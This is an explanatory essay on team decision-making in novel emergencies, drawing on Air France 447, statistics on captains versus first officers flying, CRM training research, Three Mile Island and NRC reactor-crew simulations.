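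The failure on Air France 447 was less novel than the one on US Airways 1549. A procedure covered it, and both copilots had practised that procedure in a simulator within the previous six months. But they had practised it at low altitude, without the many fault messages that appeared on this flight. They noticed the loss of airspeed readings within about 11 seconds, but neither called for the procedure. A failure covered by the manual can still be new to a crew that doesn't recognise it.

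### Two copilots and an absent captain

The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. His absence was normal, because long flights carry an extra pilot so that each can sleep in turn. But the aircraft was approaching a band of tropical storms, and the copilot at the controls had repeatedly expressed concern about it. The captain gave him no clear answer and left no instructions for crossing the storms.

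The captain also left some doubt about who would lead. Before waking the other copilot, he implied that the copilot flying from the right-hand seat would stand in for him. That copilot was 32 and had 807 hours on the aircraft type. The other, who took the captain's seat, was 37, had 4,479 hours on the type and held a management post at the airline's operations centre. The two did not quarrel over leadership, but the BEA found that it soon passed to the more experienced man without anyone transferring command to him.

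When the autopilot disconnected, the junior copilot said, "I have the controls", and the senior copilot acknowledged it. The junior copilot pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The senior copilot read out fault messages, then noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The junior copilot agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The senior copilot went back to working out the fault.

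After 46 seconds, a synthetic voice began repeating "stall". The remedy was to lower the nose, but the junior copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back on his stick. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. After about 92 seconds the senior copilot took control, but the junior copilot took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned about five seconds later, and the aircraft was soon falling at 10,000 feet per minute. Near the end, the recorder shows both copilots moving their sticks at once.

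The crew had competing explanations but never stated or tested them. The junior copilot applied full thrust, which suited a stall, but he also reduced thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which suited an aircraft flying too fast. He said, "I have the impression we have speed." The BEA thinks he may have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of high speed, because the pilots' training material linked such shaking with both stalls and high speed.

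The instrument panel showed evidence that could have settled whether the aircraft was flying too fast. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three speed displays were working and agreed on 185 knots, some 90 knots below the earlier speed. They stayed valid for roughly half a minute, while the stall warning sounded. If one pilot had said "too fast" and the other had compared the displays, they might have rejected that explanation. But the pilots had reason to distrust the displays, which they had just watched fail.

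The stall warning soon became misleading. The computers rejected readings of the wing's angle to the air when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the junior copilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A crew that did not understand why could easily have concluded that lowering the nose had made things worse.

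### Too little sharing, or nobody in charge?

This cockpit had something like a hidden profile. The junior copilot knew what he was doing with his stick, but his colleague couldn't easily see it, because an Airbus has a small stick at each pilot's side and the two don't move together. The senior copilot had noticed that the flight controls had lost some of their protections, but the junior copilot may not have taken this in. If they had put the two facts together, the stall warning would have been much easier to believe.

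They didn't share their intentions either. The junior copilot never told his colleague what height or nose angle he was aiming for. The senior copilot switched the source of the speed reading on the right-hand display without consulting him, which kept the wrong reading there for longer. In the naval experiments' terms, team informity was low.

Command failed at a different point, when nobody made sure that the junior copilot fully carried out the senior copilot's instruction to descend. The instruction was imprecise, but the BEA judged that it would have been sufficient in the short term. The senior copilot gave it within about half a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the stall warning became continuous, so the crew had already voiced the most useful advice. If he had clearly been in charge, he might have taken the controls then and lowered the nose himself.

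By the time he took the controls, clearer command would probably have come too late. He made two inputs, both to the left to level the wings, and none to change the pitch. An undisputed leader who had not recognised the stall would have been no better able to recover from it.

The uncertainty also affected the senior copilot's attention. From about 45 seconds after the disconnection, his first priority became calling the captain back, which he did repeatedly. The BEA suggests that waiting anxiously for the captain may have made him less able to take in the stall warning. Asking for help was reasonable, but a crew with a settled leader might have treated the captain as another source of advice instead of waiting for him to take charge.

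The captain's return is the best evidence that authority alone was not enough. He had 166 seconds left and undisputed command, but he had not seen how the problem began, and he never identified the stall. His copilots told him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. To diagnose the problem, he would have had to question them, and the rapid descent left little opportunity for that. By then, recovery was perhaps still possible, but only for a crew that understood the situation well.

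The crew of Air France 447 lacked both pooled judgement and clear command, though not necessarily to the same degree. The investigators set up a group that included pilots, a doctor and a cognitive science specialist to study the crew's behaviour, and they gave most weight to surprise and incomprehension. In the first minute, the copilots' failure to understand the aircraft and the breakdown of their cooperation made each other worse. An internal Air France safety review, which the BEA cites, had similarly been unable to separate situational awareness, decision-making and crew cooperation as causes across many events.

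There is also a serious argument that neither pooling nor command was the main problem. The BEA found no fault in the captain's handover of information that would have changed what followed if corrected. Its explanations included the lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, the confusing stall warning and the absence of a clear message about the speed sensors. Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise also failed to use the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. As far as anyone knows, those crews had a clearer chain of command, but they made some of the same mistakes.

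A better handover alone would therefore probably not have prevented the accident, though it might have given the crew a chance to correct the climb. The other crews' experience suggests that a pilot may easily misread this failure, so it is more important that the second pilot can step in.

### Enough time, and a known person to decide

The two cases suggest that a team can safely work on a novel problem together only if it has enough time to talk and everyone knows who will make the final decision.

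The total time before impact is a poor measure of whether a crew has enough time to confer. Flight 447 stayed in the air longer after its failure than Flight 1549 did, but its crew needed to talk more because the cause was harder to see. A better measure is how long the important options stay open. Flight 1549 probably lost the option of returning to LaGuardia within 35 seconds, and in less than a minute Flight 447 left the range in which it could fly safely.

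The US Airways crew could not stop their descent, but the Air France crew could have made more time by keeping the aircraft level. The speed readings would probably have returned while they discussed what was wrong. The crew of Flight 232 had half an hour to work on their problem together only because they first stopped the aircraft from rolling over. Somebody therefore has to control the immediate danger before a team can consult, and may have to do so without any discussion.

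The second condition can be met before anything goes wrong. The person who decides does not have to be the best at diagnosing the problem, but the others must know who it is and accept the decision. Two words were enough to transfer the controls on Flight 1549, whereas neither copilot on Flight 447 could be sure of keeping them. Regulations did not require airlines to train two copilots to work as a crew without their captain, and the BEA thought that such crews might be less well prepared for the unexpected.

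Before he went to rest, the captain could have removed much of the doubt about leadership by telling both copilots which of them was in charge and when the other should take the controls.

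## Airline crews in the record: captains' authority and what training changes

Flights 232, 1549 and 447 were too unusual to show how captains' authority affects airline crews in general. Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents*, examined 841 accidents and incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. The captain was flying in 597 (71%) and the first officer in 244 (29%). Captains and first officers usually alternate flights, so the two numbers should be about equal if it made no difference who was flying.

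The imbalance was greater in the worst events. Captains were flying in 80% of the accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair, and 4,079 of the 5,318 deaths (77%) occurred in events with a captain flying. Fatal accidents were no deadlier with a captain at the controls, but there were four times as many (72 against 18). Captains were flying in most events in every region, from 66% in North America to 83% in South America and the Caribbean.

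### Are captains' flights really riskier?

Becker and Ayton took their events from a commercial database. They left out collisions between aircraft, events during taxiing, and events listed in the database as caused entirely by technical faults. They read the reports on the remaining 2,293 events, but could tell who was flying in only 841, because investigators don't have to record it.

When one pilot had taken over from the other, Becker and Ayton counted as flying the pilot whose control inputs led to the outcome. When both had moved their controls at once, they always counted the captain. These rules could inflate the captains' total, but even when they reassigned all 107 such events from captains to first officers, captains were still flying in 490 events and first officers in 351.

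To check that captains fly about half the time, the researchers looked at collisions with birds and other wildlife, which shouldn't depend on who is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of 30 cases. This fits an even split, but the sample is small enough to also fit captains flying 60% of the time. If they did, events would be about 1.6 times as frequent on captains' flights as on first officers', instead of 2.4 times. Also using the strictest count of takeovers would then remove the difference altogether.

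Captains may also keep the harder flights for themselves, and some airlines require them to do the flying in poor weather. The wildlife check can't detect this, because captains could fly half of all flights but most of the difficult ones.

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB studied 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 to which it believed the crew had contributed. The captain was flying in 30 of them. The NTSB then set aside 22 of the accidents because circumstances such as bad weather might have favoured having the captain fly. Captains were flying in 13 of the other 15. If captains flew half of such flights, a count of 13 or more would occur by chance about once in 270 times. The NTSB drew no conclusion from this pattern, and 15 accidents is a small number, but weather probably doesn't explain all of it.

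Becker and Ayton judged that the pilots could not have prevented 19 of the accidents that destroyed aircraft. Captains were flying in 9 of these and first officers in 10. Among the 179 they judged preventable, captains were flying in 149 and first officers in 30. We would expect this if captains and first officers faced similar flights and the difference in preventable accidents came from how crews handled them. However, Becker, an airline pilot, made many of these judgements himself, knowing how each event had ended. A second examiner agreed with him about preventability in all 32 cases they both assessed, but hindsight could have influenced them both.

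### Trouble in sound aircraft

Becker and Ayton classed 777 of the 1,076 events (72.2%) as "normal operation", meaning the aircraft had no technical fault and no emergency such as a fire on board. Bad weather and time pressure counted as normal because a well-trained crew should be able to manage them. The remaining events were "non-normal", a category that combines minor faults with full emergencies.

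The 72.2% is probably too high, because Becker and Ayton had already excluded purely technical events. Their correction lowers it to about 53%. If every event they couldn't classify was also non-normal, the figure would be 29%. Even then, hundreds of crews got into trouble in aircraft with nothing wrong with them.

For 837 events they could establish both the condition of the aircraft and who was flying:

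| Condition | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 474 | 207 | 69.6% |
| Non-normal operation | 119 | 37 | 76.3% |

The gap between the two shares could easily be chance. There is no sign that captains' flights fare worse only when something breaks.

Becker and Ayton judged that poor teamwork contributed to 95% of the events in normal operation and 54% of the others. This doesn't necessarily mean that crews cooperate better in an emergency. When an aircraft that is working properly gets into trouble, it is usually because one pilot made a mistake and the other didn't correct it, which is poor teamwork almost by definition. Poor teamwork also includes more than deference, since sometimes neither pilot noticed the mistake. Still, harmful deference is evidently a danger on routine flights too, and a crew that learns to speak up only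 in emergencies will miss many chances to prevent an accident.

Few of these events can have been novel failures. A captain landing in a gusty wind has usually done it hundreds of times, so rank should be most reliable as evidence of skill in situations like this. If captains' flights still go wrong more often, something must be cancelling out the benefit of their experience.

### Workload, skill and silence

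*Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a review by Stuart Beveridge and colleagues of 18 studies on how the division of roles affects a crew. The reviewers identified three possible causes of this effect: the captain may have too much to do, the first officer may be less skilled at monitoring, or the first officer may notice a problem and say nothing. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies.

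The evidence that workload matters comes partly from a NASA simulator experiment, cited by the NTSB, in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying. Jentsch, Barnett and colleagues analysed more than 300 incident reports from a voluntary American scheme in *Who is flying this plane anyway?* (1999). They found that captains lost *situation awareness* (their grasp of what the aircraft was doing and what was happening around it) more often when flying than when monitoring. Becker and Ayton report that the captain was flying in 142 of 221 incidents in that study (64%). First officers also have to fly and think at once, but when they are flying, the captain, who makes the decisions, is free to monitor.

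First officers may also monitor less well because they have less experience. In studies Beveridge and colleagues reviewed, captains detected errors at a higher rate than first officers. More than half of the first officers in the accidents the NTSB studied were in their first year in the job. Seven of the 16 crews for which the NTSB had information were also on their first flight together, whereas at four airlines it asked, only 3% to 11% of flights had a newly paired crew.

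The NTSB found that in 31 of the 37 accidents it studied, a crew member had failed to notice or challenge someone else's error. There were 70 such failures, and in 53 of them the original error was a cause of the accident. Poor decisions made up 22% of the crews' original errors but 40% of the errors that nobody challenged. Many of these poor decisions were failures to act, such as not abandoning a bad approach. A first officer can easily point out that a switch is in the wrong position, but there may be no obvious moment to object to something the captain hasn't done, and the objection may sound like a challenge to his authority. The NTSB couldn't tell, though, whether the crew members had missed these errors or had seen them and kept quiet.

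*How role assignment impacts decision-making in high-risk environments* (Behrend and Dehais, 2020) came closer to separating the two. In the study, 62 airline pilots wore eye-trackers during a simulated approach to Munich in the rain. Half flew and half monitored, each beside a pilot of the other rank whom the researchers had told to stay neutral. At 700 feet the cockpit display began to show a tailwind above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, while the controller still reported a tailwind within the limit. The pilots could land or "go around" (abandon the approach and climb away).

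Below 200 feet, monitoring pilots directed about 23% of their glances at the wind reading and flying pilots only 6%, which supports the workload explanation. The share of glances depended on the pilots' role and not their rank, so monitoring first officers seem to have checked the wind about as much as monitoring captains, but they called for a go-around less often.

First officers may have recognised the problem but hesitated to act on it. They may also have judged the wind differently, since captains chose to go around more often overall and the pilots disagreed about whether to believe the display or the controller. The neutral partner was another limitation, because a real captain might have put more pressure on the first officer to stay quiet or asked for their opinion.

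### Warnings that sound like remarks

A junior pilot can also speak up in a way that is easy to ignore. Linguists call indirect or tentative speech *mitigated*. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, classified 1,725 utterances from the cockpit recordings of eight accidents. They developed hypotheses on two of the transcripts and tested them on the other six. Subordinates mitigated their speech more than superiors did. Mitigation also contributed when crew members failed to get a new topic discussed or a suggestion accepted by the captain.

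One of the recordings came from United Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland. The captain asked for a weight calculation based on another 15 minutes in the air. The flight engineer replied, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." His warning was accurate and fairly plain, but he didn't ask the captain to do anything. If he had asked him to land at once, the captain would have had to agree or refuse.

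All crew members spoke more directly once they knew they had a problem or an emergency. This is reassuring for an engine fire, but less so for a novel failure, which may give the crew no clear sign that anything is seriously wrong. The first person to have a vague suspicion will then probably mention it as indirectly as they would on a normal flight, when a direct warning would do the most good.

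The eight transcripts came only from accidents, and the researchers chose ones in which crew coordination had visibly broken down, so they don't show how often captains respond properly to a hint on flights that land safely. Colleagues who know one another well may understand hints perfectly. Fischer and Orasanu (1999) studied how pilots of different ranks, nationalities and sexes call attention to problems. Cultures differed in how much pilots emphasised status, but pilots asked for action in a way that matched their rank, whatever their nationality or sex. A first officer's indirectness may therefore be a widespread habit and a poor guide to how worried he is.

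The monitoring pilots in the Munich experiment did something similar. Most of them read out the wind speed and direction before calling for a go-around, and monitoring pilots made the call about three seconds later than flying pilots decided to go around. One flying pilot avoided the problem by asking his colleague in advance to tell him if the display showed more than 13 knots of tailwind, and saying they would then go around. With such an agreement, the junior pilot only has to read out a number, not criticise a decision. It works for dangers the crew can foresee, but a novel failure would need something more general, such as a rule that either pilot can stop an approach without giving a reason.

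### Using what the crew knows

A clear warning helps only if the crew responds to it sensibly. Murphy and Awe, in *Aircrew Coordination and Decisionmaking*, had six retired captains rate videotapes of 16 crews in a Boeing 707 simulator. On the way to Los Angeles, each crew got a warning that the nose wheel might not be locked, while fog was closing in and fuel was running low. They had to decide whether to try again, which other airport to use and whether to declare an emergency. After they chose an airport, the airline sent new weather information and said which airport it preferred. The researchers timed this message to make crews reconsider, although the prudent choice was to keep to their plan.

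The raters scored how well each crew gathered relevant information in time, evaluated it and used it. They also scored "command reversal", in which the first officer did much of the captain's leading or deciding. These two scores and the quality of the crew's decisions together accounted for 46% of the variation in safety. How well a crew used information and how well the captain communicated together accounted for 60% of the variation in decision quality.

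These results fit those of the naval experiments on sharing facts and weighing advice. But with only 16 crews and so many ratings to choose from, a statistical model can easily fit the data better than it would fit new crews. The same people rated both the crews' use of information and their decisions, so a crew that made a good impression could score well on both. Each problem was familiar to experienced pilots, although the combination may have been new to them.

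### Handing over the controls

If captains make worse decisions while flying, they could let the first officer fly and keep the authority to decide. Jentsch and colleagues suggested that captains consider this to free their attention for the "big picture". A 2004 report edited by Sexton, which Becker and Ayton cite, advised captains to hand over the controls whenever the workload was high. One European airline had already required first officers to fly the descent until shortly before landing so that the captain could monitor.

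If the difference in Becker and Ayton's data is due to who was flying, the potential benefit is large. First officers' flights had 244 of the 841 events. If captains' flights had been equally safe, the total would have been 488, a fall of 42%. On the strictest count of takeovers, the fall would have been 17%. If captains simply fly more often or on harder flights, the fall could be zero.

In practice, pilots seem to do the opposite. In 55 of the events one pilot announced a change of control, and in 52 of these the captain took over from the first officer. This doesn't prove that taking over was a mistake, because some captains may have stepped in to rescue a landing that was already going wrong. Handovers that prevent accidents may also never appear in an accident database.

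A captain who hands over the controls may also become absorbed in something else. This happened on American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali. Endsley notes in slides on situation awareness that the first officer was flying while the captain talked to the controller and operated the flight computer. The crew entered the letter R for the Rozo radio beacon, but in the computer's database R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from its route, and the crew took more than a minute to notice. With only two pilots, a captain who gives up the controls normally takes on the radio and the checklists, so he gains time to think only if he can postpone some of that work.

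In a novel failure, who should fly probably depends on what has failed. If the aircraft handles normally but its instruments make no sense, the first officer can fly while the captain works on the diagnosis. If the controls themselves have failed, as on United 232, flying is the hardest part of the problem, and the most junior pilot may not be the best person to do it. On US Airways 1549, the first officer knew the checklist better than the captain did. A rule that the captain should always monitor would therefore sometimes put the wrong person at the controls, though it may be better than captains' apparent habit of taking over.

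Becker and Ayton also warn that captains who never fly could lose their skill. They suggest training both pilots to command and having them swap roles after each flight, with the pilot who is not flying always in command. One person would still make the final decision, and both pilots would know before take-off who that was. The arrangement would reduce the differences in skill and status between them, so it could help whichever of the three causes matters most. No airline appears to have tested it against the present system.

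### Whether CRM training works

Researchers usually assess crew resource management (CRM) training by whether it changes what pilots think and do, and how often they have accidents. The evidence is strongest for attitudes and weakest for accidents. In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training and found that participants generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as their instructors wanted. Their 2006 update, which included other professions, found more mixed results for learning and behaviour. Neither review could establish whether the training improved safety. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large average effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge.

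Even the effect on attitudes may not last. The NTSB quotes the Federal Aviation Administration as saying that attitudes tend to return to their former levels when pilots receive no further training. Pilots may also behave better in a simulator, where they know someone is watching, than on an ordinary flight.

Becker and Ayton think CRM has failed to prevent poor teamwork. CRM training became mandatory for pilots internationally in 1995, and from 2003 American regulators called the second pilot the "pilot monitoring" instead of the "pilot not flying", to emphasise that monitoring is a job. Yet the imbalance between captains' and first officers' flights persisted, and the captains' share of events rose between 2000 and 2020. They also found poor teamwork in 730 of the 834 events for which they could judge it.

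These figures show that CRM has not solved the problem, but they can't show that it does no good. Suppose crews make 1,000 errors a year that would each cause an accident if missed, and untrained crews would catch 900 of them while trained crews catch 960. Training then prevents 60 of 100 accidents. Someone who studied only the remaining 40 would find a missed error in every one and might conclude that the training was useless. Becker and Ayton had no count of the accidents that crews prevented and no comparable group of untrained crews.

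The rise in the captains' share is weak evidence too, because a share can rise while the risk falls. If captains' flights had 70 accidents and first officers' flights had 30, and training cut these to 52 and 15, the captains' share would rise from 70% to 78% even though both kinds of flight had become safer. Becker and Ayton note that the rate of fatal accidents has fallen from about 3 per million flights in the 1960s to less than 0.5 since 2000. That fall doesn't prove that CRM works either, since aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

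Becker and Ayton argue more convincingly that training in communication can't remove all the causes. It can teach a first officer to speak up, but a captain who is busy flying may still lack the attention to take in the warning. Speaking up may also not be enough if the captain doesn't respond. Becker's doctoral thesis, *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making* (2024), reports surveys in which pilots seemed generally reluctant to take the controls from a colleague, and in which differences in status still discouraged first officers from intervening.

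American guidance issued in 2022 recommends that airlines train pilots of every rank to take over the controls when they are monitoring. European rules had required this training only for captains who instruct others. Such training should help most with familiar errors, such as continuing a bad approach, where the monitoring pilot knows what should happen. In a novel failure, the monitoring pilot may be as confused as the one flying, as the senior copilot of Air France 447 seems to have been when he took the controls.

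## Reactor control rooms: Three Mile Island and simulated emergencies

A colleague who is willing to speak up can't correct a mistake if he is just as confused as everyone else. On 28 March 1979, the entire control-room crew at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania misread its reactor for more than two hours. The operators had far more time than any of the airline crews, help from several experienced colleagues who had come in, and plenty of evidence that the reactor was losing water.

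In this kind of reactor, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. High pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. Operators regulate the pressure with a tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it. The Three Mile Island crew also treated the water level in this tank as a sign of how full the whole system was.

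Just after 4 a.m., the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all within about ten seconds. Pressure then fell and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A control panel light showed only that the electric power to open the valve had gone off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

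Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. If the crew had left them running, the accident would have remained a minor one. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators' instructors had taught them not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator named Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Water in the reactor soon began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising while the reactor emptied.

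The crew had a different explanation or response for each sign of the leak:

| Sign | What it meant | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| High water level in the pressurizer | Steam was pushing water out of the reactor | The system had too much water |
| Drain pipe below the relief valve as hot as 285°F | The valve was open | The pipe often ran hot and was still cooling down |
| Water collecting in the reactor building's sump | The system was leaking | They didn't know its source, so they stopped pumping it out |
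| Violent shaking of the pumps that circulated the coolant | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | The pumps might break, so they switched them off |

One written procedure gave a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a slight leak from one of the valves usually kept this pipe hot, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. Each explanation was plausible by itself, but a single open valve would have accounted for everything in the table.

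### Why more people did not help

Zewe, his foreman and two operators, Frederick and Craig Faust, dealt with the first stage of the accident. The same utility and the same reactor manufacturer had trained all four. Their agreement that the system had too much water was a common-cause error, because they were all applying the same lesson. If Zewe had called a vote, he would probably have become more confident in the wrong answer.

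Someone telephoned Frederick from a neighbouring building to report more than six feet of water in the sump. He confirmed the figure on the computer and, as a sensible precaution, recommended turning off the sump pumps, because he didn't know where the water came from and it might be radioactive. The fact had reached the right person, but nobody used it to question whether the valve had closed. This was therefore not a hidden profile either, in which a team fails because members keep separate facts to themselves.

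The crew also had to pick out the important signs from about 100 alarms that went off within minutes. Faust said later that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. Eight minutes into the accident, the crew found that two closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and Faust opened them. The closed valves had no significant effect on the outcome, but they gave the crew another problem to think about while the reactor lost water.

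The crew said that they had never experienced such a combination of events in the plant or in training. By that standard the failure was novel, although the procedures covered parts of it, but it was not new to the industry. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, a relief valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising, but about 20 minutes after the valve stuck, someone closed the block valve, a backup valve on the same line. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the incident had no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, both investigated the incident but disregarded several warnings that operators needed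 clear instructions for such an event. The crew at Three Mile Island therefore needed knowledge that existed elsewhere, and more colleagues from their own plant were unlikely to have it.

### What a newcomer could see

The Three Mile Island crew closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. The official inquiry left open what prompted them to close it. The usual explanation is that a newly arrived supervisor took a fresh look at the instruments. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift did suggest closing the valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Leland Rogers, the manufacturer's representative at the site, recalled that he had asked during a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. whether the block valve was shut, and that someone in the control room went to find out.

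In two of these three versions, the idea came from someone who had not spent the night in the control room, which might have helped. The incoming supervisor had probably had much the same training as the crew, so he was just as likely to have learned the wrong lesson about the pressurizer. But he hadn't spent two hours explaining the signs away one at a time, so he could consider the low pressure, high water level and hot drain pipe together without having to admit that he had been wrong about any of them. Rogers had even less contact with the crew's reasoning. He also worked for the company that had investigated Davis-Besse and, whether or not he had that incident in mind, he asked about something a person could check in a minute.

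A fresh look didn't always work, though. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and immediately noticed the central contradiction. He had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was low. Yet the valve stayed open for more than an hour and a half after he arrived. Other managers also came in before or around the time it closed. Counting only the newcomer who was present when things improved would overestimate what newcomers can do.

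The crew still misunderstood the reactor's condition after closing the valve. The pressure began to rise, which was evidence that water had been escaping through that valve, but the operators did not turn the emergency pumps back up for nearly another hour, and then kept them on for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. Someone had correctly decided to close the valve, perhaps by elimination, but the crew did not infer that the reactor had lost water and needed more. A newcomer who recommends an action is more useful if they also explain the reason for it.

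### Emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover

Plants can try to protect against crews' misdiagnoses by giving them exact instructions. By the early 1990s, American operators had emergency procedures specifying which instruments to check and how to respond to each reading. If these procedures covered every situation, it would hardly matter how the crew made decisions or whether they understood the failure.

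Roth, Mumaw and Lewis tested this idea for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994, NUREG/CR-6208). Up to 11 crews at each of two plants went through two emergencies on their plant's training simulator, giving 38 cases in all. Some crews were working shifts at the time, and others were office staff renewing their licences. A full crew had five members. A supervising operator read the procedures aloud and directed two operators at the panels, while a technical adviser monitored the plant's overall condition. The shift supervisor, the most senior member, approved major actions.

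One simulated emergency began when the steam generators lost their water supply. While trying to restore it, the crews had to follow a procedure that involved opening and then closing the relief valve on the pressurizer. As at Three Mile Island, the valve failed to close completely, although the panel indicated that it had. The procedure did not help the crews find this second fault. They were also deliberately cooling the reactor, which lowered the pressure and could explain the early signs of a leak. Most crews still found the leak, though two of the ten that faced one version of the emergency had trouble identifying it. The comparison with 1979 is loose, because these crews knew that they were in an exercise and had no doubt heard of Three Mile Island. Still, it shows how later crews can come to recognise a failure that was once novel.

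The other emergency was harder to diagnose. Water from the high-pressure reactor leaked into a cooling system that was built for much lower pressure and lay partly outside the reactor's protective containment building. A relief valve in that system sent the water to a tank inside containment, where the tank burst and set off radiation alarms. The event therefore looked like an ordinary leak inside the building, and the crews followed the procedure for one. At the first plant, a pipe in the low-pressure system then broke and spilled radioactive water outside containment. When the crews reached the relevant step, they found an instruction to try to identify and isolate the leak, but no explanation of how to do it.

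### How one crew found the leak

The best early clue was an alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system, which came on just before or as the reactor shut down. Six of the 11 crews at the first plant missed it among the other alarms. All five crews that noticed it then checked the system's gauges, but only one of the other six did. Four of the six learned of the problem only when an instructor, playing a worker in the next building, telephoned with a report or a strong hint.

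The remaining two crews had neither the alarm nor the phone call. One of them, Crew J, worked it out. About 29 minutes after the shutdown, the supervising operator held what he called a conference. He reminded the others that there was radiation both inside and outside containment, and that one of the first alarms had come from the tank that later burst. He thought the leak was flowing into that tank. The crew spread out drawings of the pipework and looked for everything that fed the tank.

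One of the panel operators suspected the seals of the main coolant pumps. The supervising operator asked what would happen if they closed the lines from the seals, and once the crew agreed it would do no harm, he had them closed. The reactor pressure kept falling, so within a couple of minutes they had ruled out the seals. The supervising operator then asked why they had dismissed the low-pressure system earlier, and asked the technical adviser which alarms had come on before the shutdown. The adviser found the missed alarm on the printout.

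The crew now thought that water was flowing backwards through leaking valves into the low-pressure system, which would explain everything they had seen. They could stop the flow by closing another valve, but one operator objected because this would disable part of the emergency cooling during a leak. Another replied that the reactor's pressure was still too high for the affected pump to add any water, so they would lose nothing for the moment. The supervising operator took the proposal to the shift supervisor, who went to call the duty manager, and the exercise ended a few minutes later.

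Crew J pooled its judgement differently from the crew at Three Mile Island. Its members tested a theory with a safe action, watched the result and dropped the theory when the pressure didn't respond. They also went back to the record of the first events, so they did not depend on anyone remembering one alarm among many. At Three Mile Island, closing the block valve would have been a similar test. The crew could have closed it at any time in the first two hours without first agreeing that the relief valve was open.

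Roth and colleagues chose Crew J to illustrate good work, so it wasn't typical. But other crews also drew on several members. Ten of the 11 crews considered closing the valve that isolated the low-pressure system, and in six of those ten, one of the two panel operators suggested it. The supervising operator made the final decision after asking for the others' views and getting the shift supervisor's approval.

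By the end, eight of the 11 crews had a specific, plausible explanation for all the symptoms. Another knew only that something was wrong with the low-pressure system. The other two, including Crew L, believed there were two separate leaks. Crew L had started with the same clues as Crew J but never traced the problem.

Crew L's shift supervisor and technical adviser, however, knew the scenario in advance and had instructions to keep out of the diagnosis, which left two or three people to work on it. A crew at the other plant also had two members who had to keep quiet, but it correctly traced the leaks in its version of the scenario. Two cases with opposite results can't show how many people a diagnosis needs, but it would be unfair to blame Crew L's failure on poor teamwork.

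The simulations provide only slight evidence that someone new to a scene is more likely to correct a mistaken diagnosis. Five of the 11 crews began with an unlikely explanation, and three later replaced it with a better one. Roth and colleagues report that in all three crews the better explanation came from someone other than the person who suggested the first, and they connect this with the argument about newcomers. But everyone in these crews had been there from the start. And if each of five members were equally likely to think of the better explanation, the chance of it coming from a different person all three times would be about half (0.8³ = 0.51). Crew J is also a doubtful example because, according to the transcript, the operator who first suspected the pump seals was also the first to suggest that water was flowing backwards, after his colleagues had reopened the question and found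 the alarm.

### What distinguished the better crews

At the second plant, Roth and colleagues modified the leak so that the early alarm never sounded. Five of the nine crews they analysed still realised early that this was not an ordinary leak, because humidity and pressure inside containment had risen less than they expected given how fast the reactor was losing water. Their theory was clear enough that they knew what else they should see if it was right. The Three Mile Island crew mostly asked whether each new sign could fit their theory, which is a much easier test for a theory to pass.

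In one crew the shift supervisor noticed that the tank had burst but never told anyone, so the supervising operator, who was directing the response, didn't learn of it. The crew found the problem in the low-pressure system late, when an operator happened to notice a strange pressure reading during another step. Research on the authority gradient concentrates on juniors who keep quiet, but a senior person can also withhold a fact, perhaps because he assumes everyone has seen it.

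The crews also had to balance tracing the leak against continuing with the procedure, which would eventually lead them to cool the reactor and lower its pressure. Ten crews alternated between the two tasks, and six split up, with one group tracing the leak while the supervising operator and the rest carried on with the procedure. The crews that split up took 33 minutes on average to reach the cooldown stage, compared with 52 minutes for those that alternated.

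Part of this gap arises because most of the crews that alternated were at the second plant, where alternating was particularly slow. If the two kinds of crew had been spread across the plants in the same proportions, the gap would have been about 13 minutes instead of 19. Roth and colleagues didn't tell crews how to organise themselves, so more capable crews may have been more willing to split up. The comparison also leaves out the four crews at the first plant that never reached the cooldown stage.

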